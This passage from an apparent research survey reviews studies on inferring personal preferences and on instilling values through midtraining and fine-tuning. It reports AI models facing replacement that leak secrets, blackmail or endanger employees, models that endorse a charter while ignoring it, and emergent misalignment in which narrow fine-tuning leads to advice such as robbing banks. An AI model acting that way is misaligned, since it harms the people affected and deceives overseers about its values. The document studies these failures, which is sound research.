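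*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a system that calculates how informative its questions would be, which GPT-4 did not do. CAPE first learns from many complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions about how they want a problem explained, and after each answer it updates its estimate of their preferences by Bayes' rule. It usually picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most.

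In one example of CAPE, two users answer whether they want a conversational tone. The user who says yes then gets a question about humour, while the user who says no gets one about formal definitions. CAPE can also infer preferences that its questions didn't cover.

For comparison, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to ask questions, rewarding it only for how well its final explanation suited the user. In one medical problem, this model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on checking, storytelling and preventing errors. None of the eight cared about any of these. The reward probably provided too little feedback for the model to learn which questions were useful.

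The scores below are averages over four kinds of problem. An explanation written with no information about the user scores 0, and one written with the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to ask | 5 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |

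CAPE did best, but using other people's average preferences without asking the person anything came within about five points of it. Choosing the questions well helped only a little, since five chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones. Most of CAPE's advantage came from modeling how preferences correlate.

This could be a problem for someone with an unusual combination of preferences. Most people who care about fresh ingredients may also avoid fat, so a system like CAPE might infer from the cook's first answer that she wouldn't want the pork belly. It would have to ask about fat to find out whether that was true. The test also used simulated users, who answered questions about a fixed list of preferences, but the cook may care about something that isn't on any list.

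In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) found that the choice of questions had a larger effect. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a Bayesian program that asked simulated users to compare films. After ten comparisons, the film the trained model recommended was on average about a tenth of the way down the user's ranking of 40 unseen films, compared with about halfway down before training. Models trained to imitate a program that asked the most informative questions consistently did better than those trained on one that asked random questions.

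These users' preferences for different film attributes were unrelated, so an answer about one attribute gave no information about the others, and a poorly chosen question was harder to make up for. This may explain the difference from CAPE. The skill also transferred little to a kind of task the model hadn't trained on.

### When a few good examples are enough

The theory of machine teaching and the results on articulation conflict less than they seem to. Two meals can convey the cook's cut-off because they give the learner information it doesn't have. When a model labels the examples itself, even cleverly chosen ones contain little that is new to it.

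Examples may also have helped so little because they were chosen for the wrong learner. In one of Spangher and colleagues' tests, two smaller models picked six examples for Llama-3.3-70B, which did no better with them than with random ones. When Llama-3.3-70B picked the examples itself, recovery rose by 0.028 bits over the definition alone, the largest average gain in any of the main tests. That was 0.014 to 0.026 bits more than with random examples. The test used only 48 concepts, so the advantage over random examples could be chance, but we would expect it if examples have to suit the particular learner.

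No study has compared these methods by giving people the same few minutes for each, using a current model, and scoring the results on disagreement cases. The study of comment filters came close, but it used a much stronger model for the written prompts than for the labels. A model may apply a definition badly, as Llama-3.3-70B probably did when it rejected every text for 121 concepts. But the strongest current models readily adopt a new meaning when a prompt states it. The evidence that they can infer an unusual rule from examples is much weaker.

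The cook could therefore begin by writing that healthy meals are cooked from scratch with few ingredients, then answer the model's questions about anything this leaves open. If she can't say how much packet sauce is too much, she can label two versions of the same stew, one with slightly more sauce than she would accept and one with slightly less. Her definition already establishes that packets matter, so two examples may be enough to show the model where her limit is.

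## Do values trained from examples carry over to new situations?

The cook could complete her definition with two example stews because she knew which cases it left undecided. Developers who want a model to be honest, or to accept being switched off, can't list all the situations in which those values will matter. They fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour and hope it will act on the same values in other situations. But such examples can fit several values, just as examples in a prompt can fit several rules.

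Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a model trained on examples of a value may not apply it outside the situations in those examples, or that a narrow set of examples may change the model's behaviour almost everywhere. Several teams have tried to prevent the first failure by explaining the examples to the model before training it on them, with mixed results.

### One taste in cheese, two explanations

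*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and why. A language model writes many varied documents that discuss the spec. The model being trained learns from these documents during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. It learns to imitate example conversations only later, during fine-tuning.

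Their simplest test used two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained. One copy was trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both were then trained on identical chats in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These chats fit either explanation, as well as a taste in cheese that reflected no wider value.

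The two models generalized differently. The first preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which the chats never mentioned. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The pattern held on average over four training runs.

Training on documents about a liking for American things might make a model pro-American even without the cheese chats. Li and colleagues therefore also tested models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not the cheese chats. These models showed the values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats.

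Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the test on six models and calculated the combined effect more strictly. If T is how often a model expresses a value, the quantity of interest is:

[T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only)] − [T(documents only) − T(neither)]

The first bracket is the documents' effect when the model also trains on the cheese chats, and the second is their effect when it doesn't. A positive result means the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese chats. A result of zero means the combined effect of the documents and the chats equals the sum of their separate effects.

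| Model | Affordability | Pro-American views |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 (unclear) | +0.16 |
| Gemma | +0.12 | +0.04 (barely clear) |
| OLMo | −0.01 (unclear) | +0.09 |
| Qwen | −0.03 (unclear) | +0.02 (unclear) |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.20 | +0.01 (unclear) |
| Granite | +0.08 | +0.06 |

"Unclear" means that the 95% confidence interval includes zero. Seven of the twelve results were positive and none was clearly negative, so the effect is probably real, but it is small and hard to predict. Llama learned the American explanation but not the affordable one, and Nemo did the reverse. Baines and colleagues trained each model only once and had to reconstruct some of the original materials, so some of the variation may be noise.

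### From cheese to harmful actions

Li and colleagues also tested a more serious value, using a scenario in which a model works as a company's email agent and learns from its messages that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee. The spec for this test explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't let the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

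The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations with one question and one answer, so they looked nothing like the email task. For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents. This is the first stage of a method called deliberative alignment. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
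|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor example conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations with reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The result has replicated well. Baines and colleagues measured rates of 3% and 11% in the models that Li and colleagues had released, and 6% in their own retrained version of Qwen2.5.

These models were trained on the documents after instruction training. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a co-author said the team normally uses the documents earlier, before a model has learned to identify itself as, say, Llama. The team changed the order here to see whether the method could improve finished models.

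The documents also reduced the number of examples the models needed. With documents, Qwen2.5 did about as well as it did without them on 40 times as many examples. Qwen3 needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples, depending on whether the examples included reasoning. But with 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 took almost no harmful actions even without documents. Midtraining may therefore help most when examples are scarce, though a harder test might have shown a difference even with 80,000 examples.

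#### Whether reasons work better than rules

Developers disagree about whether a spec should rely on clear rules or on explanations that help a model use its judgement. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed rules to match the second's length. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

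Both additions reduced harmful actions. They differed more in how often the models misused the rules, by reinterpreting their own safety policies to justify doing harm:

| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Explaining the reason for a rule probably makes this kind of misuse harder because it limits how the model can interpret the rule. If the cook explains that she avoids packets because she wants to know what is in her food, the model is less likely to accept packet soup poured into a bowl.

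Anthropic found a similar result in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to act harmfully in similar scenarios lowered the average rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

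The same improvement came from a much smaller and less similar set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. That set also reduced misaligned behaviour more on a broader assessment. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. A model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, but the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too.

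### What 164 contrary examples can undo

In these experiments, nearly all the fine-tuning examples supported the value in the documents or at least fitted it. Real training data is less consistent, so Baines and colleagues tested what happens when a few examples contradict that value.

Researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which bases assignments on factors such as a crew's skill and how many runs it has already had that year, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and others on documents about clerks who maximize profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on assignments where the motives led to different choices.

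The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, after midtraining on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words).

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents: follows charter | Profit documents: picks cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| All 8,192 fit both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 164 replaced with contrary examples | 13% | 46% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents almost completely determined the model's motive. Replacing 2% of the examples largely reversed this result for the model trained on charter documents and left the other model close to evenly split. Two smaller models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, also lost most of their preference for the charter. More midtraining helped only a little.

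In one respect, the models were right to respond so strongly to the 164 contrary examples. The other 8,028 examples fit both motives, so they provide no evidence about which one is correct. All the evidence comes from these 164, and they all favor the same motive. If each multiplied the odds by 19, as the cook's pork belly did, together they would change the odds by a factor of more than 10^200, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior.

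Real training data may contain contrary examples by accident. For example, a developer might reward a model for finishing tasks without noticing that it broke a rule to finish a few of them. If nothing else in the data distinguishes following the rule from taking the shortcut, those few cases could determine what the model learns.

In another experiment, the team used 80% ambiguous examples, 10% that favoured the charter and 10% that favoured profit. Most of the effect of midtraining disappeared. This result is harder to justify, because for a learner considering only those two motives, the last two groups should cancel out and the learner should fall back on its prior. The models may have learned that clerks have no single motive, which would also fit the examples.

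Contrary examples did less damage in the test with the email agent. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's good examples with bad ones. Harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents still helped a lot, probably because the other 98% of the examples showed the right behaviour rather than merely being consistent with it. But with 20% bad examples, the rate of harmful actions with the documents was back at 67%, about where it had started.

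Li and colleagues had reported more resistance to bad examples. However, their measurements began at about 50% harmful actions with no bad examples, though elsewhere they reported 5% for the same training. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, so the newer figures are more informative.

#### Endorsing the charter and ignoring it

The contrary examples hardly changed what the clerk models said about the charter. In conversation, the model that followed the charter 13% of the time knew its clauses and endorsed it about as readily as the model that followed it 90% of the time, so only asking the models about their values would have shown almost no difference between them.

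The charter also still had some influence on the choices. In the main test, the crew it required cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest one, on average. When the researchers set the price difference at various levels, the model with contrary examples followed the charter less as the difference grew. The model with only ambiguous examples was much less sensitive to price. So the contrary examples seem to have taught the model to weigh the charter against cost.

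### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers hope midtraining will teach behaviour they can't demonstrate. If a spec has a hundred rules and the examples cover sixty, they want the model to follow the other forty as well.

The charter had seven rules for choosing a crew, all of which appeared in the documents. The fine-tuning examples in this experiment all followed the charter, but only five of its rules ever determined the answer. The models learned those five fully, even when their midtraining had used unrelated documents.

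Midtraining on the charter also helped with the two remaining rules. GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with them rose from 19% to 53%, while Gemma 3 27B improved less, reaching 37% from a starting rate of 26%. Both models still broke or overlooked these rules about half the time or more. Many of the documents contained worked cases of clerks applying the rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced those cases with descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models, so some of it came from examples in the documents rather than from explanations.

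A second experiment used Python 4, a fictional version of the programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Fine-tuning on programs that demonstrated four of its rules made the models follow those rules more often, but they followed four other rules, which appeared only in the documents, less often than before. This may be because the models took the example programs as a complete picture of Python 4.

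#### When rewards replace examples

So far, the clerk models had learned by imitating the right assignments. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to a high reward. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning, so it matters whether midtrained values last through it.

Baines and colleagues compared the two methods on a version of Gemma 4, using assignments that fit both motives. With imitation, the model that had the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and every model chose the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time. Choosing by price earned the same reward as following the charter, so the reward did not steer a model away from comparing prices if it had started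 that way.

When the model could reason first, the documents gave it a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward. It often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting the documents word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. It may have forgotten or disregarded some of the rules.

### Why developers got different results

Three AI developers have reported attempts at midtraining, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports the most negative result. The team trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had extensive training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics and code, with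 no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three copies ranked in the expected order. The differences shrank in more realistic tests. In conversation, the documents about good and bad AIs mostly had similar effects, and both kinds usually made the model behave better than no documents did. When the models worked as agents, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggested that either kind of document might make the model more alert to possible misconduct, which would explain why stories about bad AIs sometimes helped.

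Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team (2026) had more success with Gemini 3 Flash. It trained the model on documents describing Gemini as having certain good traits, then on conversations in which the assistant showed those traits. In most of the conversations, the user asked for difficult advice. The four tests were quite different, and included a simulated therapy client with worsening delusions and tasks in which breaking a rule would improve the result. Fine-tuning on the conversations helped on all four tests. The documents helped on most of them, and often added to the gain from the conversations.

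The team got these results after many weeks of failed attempts. The early models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much like the clerk that endorsed its charter but didn't follow it. The team thinks it helped to plan which trait each document would show, how and why, and to have a model criticize and rewrite the drafts. It did not test these changes separately.

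Anthropic's results are also positive. Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

| | What the documents described | Examples of the values afterwards | Reinforcement learning | Effect on unfamiliar tests |
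|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and its reasons | Yes | None | Large |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini with good traits | Yes | None | Positive on most tests |
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, and stories | In some versions | On avoiding harm | Positive, and it lasted |
| OpenAI | Various AIs behaving well | No | On reasoning tasks | No consistent effect |

The teams that succeeded described the particular model they were training, or gave it examples of the values afterwards, or both. OpenAI did neither. Its documents were about other, mostly fictional AIs, and nothing in the later training linked those AIs to the model. But Kutasov and colleagues got good results from stories about AIs in general, so this can't be the whole explanation.

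The experiments also used different rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported the values in the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct answers in reasoning tasks, and Baines and colleagues rewarded assignments that fit both motives. Whether midtrained values survive reinforcement learning may depend on whether the rewards favour them. No study has yet tested this by changing only the rewards, and the experiments also differ in their models, documents and amounts of training.

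### When narrow examples teach something broad

The Gemini team also ran into the opposite problem. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, it wrote examples of an assistant doing so. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team thinks this happened because every example paired an unclear request with a clarifying question, so the model could do just as well in training by always asking.

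This happens in finished products too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a search that found models from several leading developers refusing, contradicting the user or writing code when they shouldn't. Rewording the prompts reduced these failures only slightly, so they didn't depend much on the exact wording.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Harmless examples can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. In *Weird Generalization*, from December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century.

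Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that other training data can have the same effect as insecure code. They wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong ones.

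#### Why the broad lesson is easier

The model doesn't learn the narrow lesson, even though all its examples were about cars. When the cook picks her own dishes, narrow examples are evidence for a narrow concept. In fine-tuning they usually aren't, because the model learns to predict the answer to a question, not which questions people will ask. "Gives bad advice about cars" and "gives bad advice" predict the same answers to questions about cars, so which one the model learns depends on its prior.

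Pretraining seems to make a model more likely to learn the broad lesson, because the model has read about many malicious characters but probably very few who are helpful about everything except cars. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made their answers less misaligned.

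Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in a single area, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so the broad behaviour must have been easy for the model to learn. The reasoning of some of the models included references to a "bad boy persona".

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fit the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong case of one. Such models may still exist, since they tried only some schedules on one set of examples, but ordinary training apparently doesn't produce them easily.

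#### How far the lesson spreads

A model with emergent misalignment behaves worse on some prompts than on others. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 prompts were to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, the models gave more malicious answers to prompts closer to the examples. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and training sets, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They plotted averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the answer to a single prompt is probably harder to predict.

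The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. Bad medical advice caused less misalignment when the researchers rewrote it as computer code, and insecure code caused more when they rewrote it as advice. On average, the code versions were about half as effective at causing misalignment as the conversational versions.

Li, Dai and colleagues took their results as evidence that the model does not adopt an evil persona. When they told a model in the prompt to be evil, distance made no difference, as they would expect from a complete change of character. Their results rule out such a complete change, but fine-tuning could still make a toxic character more active, especially in situations that resemble the examples. Wang and colleagues' experiments support this weaker claim.

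Other studies suggest that the term "emergent misalignment" covers several different behaviors. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice leads them to make harmful recommendations. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that after fine-tuning on unusual but harmless aesthetic tastes, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned. An earlier study had found 4.0% after fine-tuning on deliberately bad code. At such low rates, some of the measured misalignment may just be odd behavior caused by unusual training.

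#### Keeping a lesson narrow

The simplest way to limit the spread of a behaviour is to teach it less strongly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the more strongly a model learned a behaviour in its training area, the more the behaviour appeared elsewhere. The relationship was similar for Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mainly by weakening the intended lesson. Fine-tuning only the later layers of the network worked better. For unsafe behaviour, it reduced the spread while keeping most of the lesson.

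How far a learned behaviour spreads also depends on the context of the training examples. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that learned a behaviour under a particular opening instruction. The behaviour spread further to other contexts when the model's internal state under that instruction was closer to its state with no instruction. Training the model first without an instruction brought these states closer together, and behaviours it later learned under an instruction then spread more widely. Developers often fine-tune in several stages, so an early stage could unintentionally make behaviour learned in a later one spread further.

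Wang and colleagues found that further training on about 200 examples of good behaviour fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports equally quick repairs at first, but traces them largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths matched, further training could switch the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Developers who rely on such a repair should check that the model hasn't just learned to associate good behaviour with answers of a certain length.

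*Inoculation Prompting* presents a preventive method that changes what the examples mean. During training, the prompt openly asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as insecure code, and developers leave that request out when they use the model. An assistant would be expected to write insecure code when asked, so the examples put less pressure on the model to change in general. The method reduced emergent misalignment. The same reasoning explains an earlier finding that equally insecure code did little harm when the user in the examples wanted it for teaching, since the request gave the assistant an innocent reason to write it.

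## What can a test on personal concepts show about specifying values?

The fine-tuning experiments were meant to give models values directly. Most of the other experiments only tested whether a model could learn what someone meant by a word. The argument that this also matters for values is that people use concepts to state their values and act on them. If a parent wants her children to eat healthily, for example, what she values depends on what she counts as healthy. An AI system that gets her concept wrong will aim for the wrong meals, however faithfully it follows her instruction.

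Some plans for AI safety depend on systems getting such concepts right. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training AI systems on a learned model of what users want. It assumed that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy", partly because neural networks had already learned to tell cats from dogs using labelled pictures. But nearly everybody agrees about which animals are cats, so a network can learn the concept from anyone's labels. That success doesn't show that a system can learn an intention that other people don't share, which is the ability that disagreement cases measure.

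### How a misread concept becomes a misread value

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a young child and an adult sharing juice. The child believes that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Both may want a fair division and still disagree about which division is fair. If the child protested at getting the short glass, an observer who assumed that the child understood volume would have to explain the protest some other way, perhaps as a fondness for tall glasses.

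*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, the 2023 paper by Rane and colleagues, gives this mistake a mathematical form. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and works out which rewards would explain the actions. By Bayes' rule, the standard observer computes

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

where R is how much the person values each outcome and ∝ means "is proportional to". This observer assumes that the person sees the situation as it really is. The alternative is to infer two things together:

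P(R, C | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, C) × P(R, C)

Here C is the person's construal, the simplified picture of the situation she uses to plan. It leaves out features she hasn't noticed or doesn't think about.

In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way into the bakery's courtyard is through an unlocked building. Alice thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. The standard observer concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

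To see how the second formula avoids this, suppose the observer watches Alice on three maps. On the first, she can reach the bakery by the street, and she goes there. On the other two, the bakery is enclosed, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and that the four combinations below were equally likely before the observer watched her.

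| What Alice prefers | Does she know about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of her three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | no | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| Restaurant | yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Restaurant | no | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

The standard observer considers only the rows marked "yes". On those rows, the trips are 19 times as probable if Alice prefers the restaurant as they are if she prefers the bakery, so this observer gives the bakery a 5% chance of being her favourite. An observer who considers all four rows gives it a 91% chance.

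Most of the difference comes from the first trip. If the observer had seen only the other two, even the second formula would have given the bakery only 35%. Allowing for Alice's construal keeps the observer from making a confident mistake, but the observer still needs a case where the rival explanations predict different behaviour.

Rane and colleagues ran both kinds of inference on simulated walkers in three small grids, with similar results. When a walker hadn't noticed the shortcuts and reached its preferred goal only once in three trips, the standard method inferred the wrong goal with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one.

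They also showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether it had noticed the shortcuts. At least 98% inferred the preference correctly in the three easier scenarios, and 70% did in the hard one. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and 0.757 with the standard one, though each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions told participants that some walkers might overlook the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that people can reason about someone else's construal once they know to consider it, but not how often they would think of it themselves.

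The paper also gives an upper limit on the damage from ignoring construals. It compares what the two observers would achieve if each acted on what it had learned, and the difference is at most

γ × R_max × d / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward, γ is the fraction of its value a reward keeps with each step of delay, and d is how far the person's picture of the situation is from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 2. If γ is 0.9 and d is 0.01, the limit is 0.9 times the largest reward, so a nearly correct assumption about the person's picture does little harm. If γ is 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the same d raises the limit to 99 times the largest reward.

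The formula doesn't help in Alice's case. She expects a wall where there is an open door, so d is 2. With γ at 0.9, the limit is 180 times the largest reward, but no two plans in such a world can differ by more than 20 times that reward. The simulations are better evidence that the damage can happen.

Alice's case also differs from the cook's because Alice has a fact wrong, and she would be glad if a system corrected it and led her to the bakery. The cook has made no mistake about "healthy", so a system would be wrong to correct her. The observer in the grids also had only one feature to consider, which the researchers had built into its model, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless features. Their work supports the claim that misreading a concept can lead to misreading a value, but it doesn't show how hard it is to find someone's concept among all the possible ones.

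### Judging new cases by their likeness to old ones

A learner that has the right features still has to decide which new cases resemble the ones it has seen. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot assistant that steals some candy and gets a penalty. Its owner wants it to avoid other actions she would consider harmful, without having to try each one first. The robot can do this only if it groups actions roughly as she does.

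The researchers tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and difficulty, and the researchers averaged 20 ratings for each. A simple learning program then tried to find highly rated actions by choosing actions and receiving their ratings. It predicted the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar ones, using fixed similarities supplied by a language model. The program learned on 25 of the actions and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

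Wynn and colleagues repeated this with about 20 language models and compared each model's similarity judgements with people's. For five of the ten qualities, the table shows how strongly the human-likeness of these judgements correlated with two results. A positive number means that models with more human-like judgements tended to do better on the result in the middle column, but worse on the one in the last column.

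| Quality | Correlation with average rating on unseen actions | Correlation with number of low-rated choices while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.17 |

More human-like similarities helped the program generalize on nine of the ten qualities. The evidence that they also made learning safer is weaker than the researchers suggest, because for morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, programs with more human-like similarities made slightly more low-rated choices while learning.

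Difficulty is the exception that matters most for personal concepts. Wynn and colleagues suspect that human-like similarities didn't help with difficulty because what is difficult depends on the person. Enjoyability also depends on the person, and it had the next-lowest correlation, which fits their explanation. But the program always learned an average of 20 people's ratings, so the study didn't test whether it could learn one person's. The researchers suggest trying the individual's own similarity judgements. For example, the cook would judge roast pork belly to be like lentil soup, but most people would put it closer to the nuggets.

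In a control experiment, the program made fewer bad choices when its measure of similarity matched the target. When it judged similarity by the length of the descriptions, it made 594 immoral choices in 1,000 steps, compared with 38 when it used people's judgements of similarity. When the target was length itself, it made 72 low-rated choices using people's judgements and 31 using length. In simulations, using a sufficiently wrong measure of similarity was worse than using none.

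### Harms that no example could rule out

The cook's test is also limited because she can only label meals that exist or that she can imagine. In *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*, a post quoted at length in the 2019 retrospective, Steiner described a system for which this limit would be dangerous. One part of the system learns to predict the world from unlabelled data. A second part uses a few labelled examples of good behaviour to learn which states of that world are good. The system then acts to bring about whatever the second part classifies most strongly as good.

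Rare mistakes matter far more in such a system. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 possible meals. A cook who used it to sort her own recipes would hardly notice. But if a system invents a million meals and serves the one with the highest score, the classifier will wrongly accept about 100 of them, and the meal served could be one of those. Doing well on forty held-out meals can't rule this out.

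The burrito example in the comments on *Communicating concepts in value learning* illustrates a mistake of this kind. The commenter imagined an AI with superhuman engineering ability that has seen millions of acceptable burritos and millions of bad burritos and other objects. The AI then makes a burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside. A system that judges by overall resemblance would accept this burrito, because it matches the good examples in every other respect. None of the examples contained such a robot, because nobody could build one, so more examples from the same source wouldn't help.

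Steiner replied that the comparison should use features the system has learned from observing the world in general, which might include whether something is safe to eat. Steiner doubted that even a superintelligence would learn such a feature from a million detailed scans of burritos, and would trust it more if it had also seen what happens to people who eat them. Today's language models have read a lot about what happens to people who eat things and would know that the robot was dangerous, so the burrito is less of a problem for them than for the system the commenter had in mind. A hazard that nobody has written about would still be a problem for them.

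*Conservative concept boundary*, from Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, suggests instead learning a concept that is both simple and narrow. Suppose a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which are very unlike the examples. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is narrower and still simple. Similarly, a narrow concept of a burrito might exclude one containing ricin even if the person never thought to label such a burrito as bad. The system could also ask the person to check any step in its plan that was unlike what people normally do, such as building a burrito molecule by molecule.

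This caution favors the narrow concept because wrongly accepting something would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. It differs from the size principle, which applies only when someone picks the examples from the concept. Here the learner chooses the numbers and the person only labels them, so the labels fit "odd numbers" and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" equally well. Arbital also warns that a powerful enough search might find dangerous cases even inside a narrow concept.

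A cautious model works less well for people with unusual concepts. If the cook has labelled only soups and stews, the model will reject the pork belly she would include, or keep asking about it. That is a small nuisance in a kitchen, and probably worth accepting where a mistake could kill someone.

In a comment on Arbital, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that if a small model seemed to learn a concept perfectly in a toy experiment, he would object that the test problems were the same as the training problems. The cook can partly answer this objection by leaving a whole kind of food, such as desserts, out of her examples and testing the model on it. She would then learn how well the model applies her concept to unfamiliar cases, but only to cases she can judge herself.

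The world may also change in ways that make judging harder. Alignment Newsletter's *Developing a theory of values to solve extrapolation issues* summarizes an argument by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that different kinds of evidence about people's values, such as their actions, words and facial expressions, mostly agree now but may not once AI systems have greatly changed people's surroundings. A test carried out while these kinds of evidence agree can't show which of them a system has learned to follow.

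### Whether extending a concept takes values

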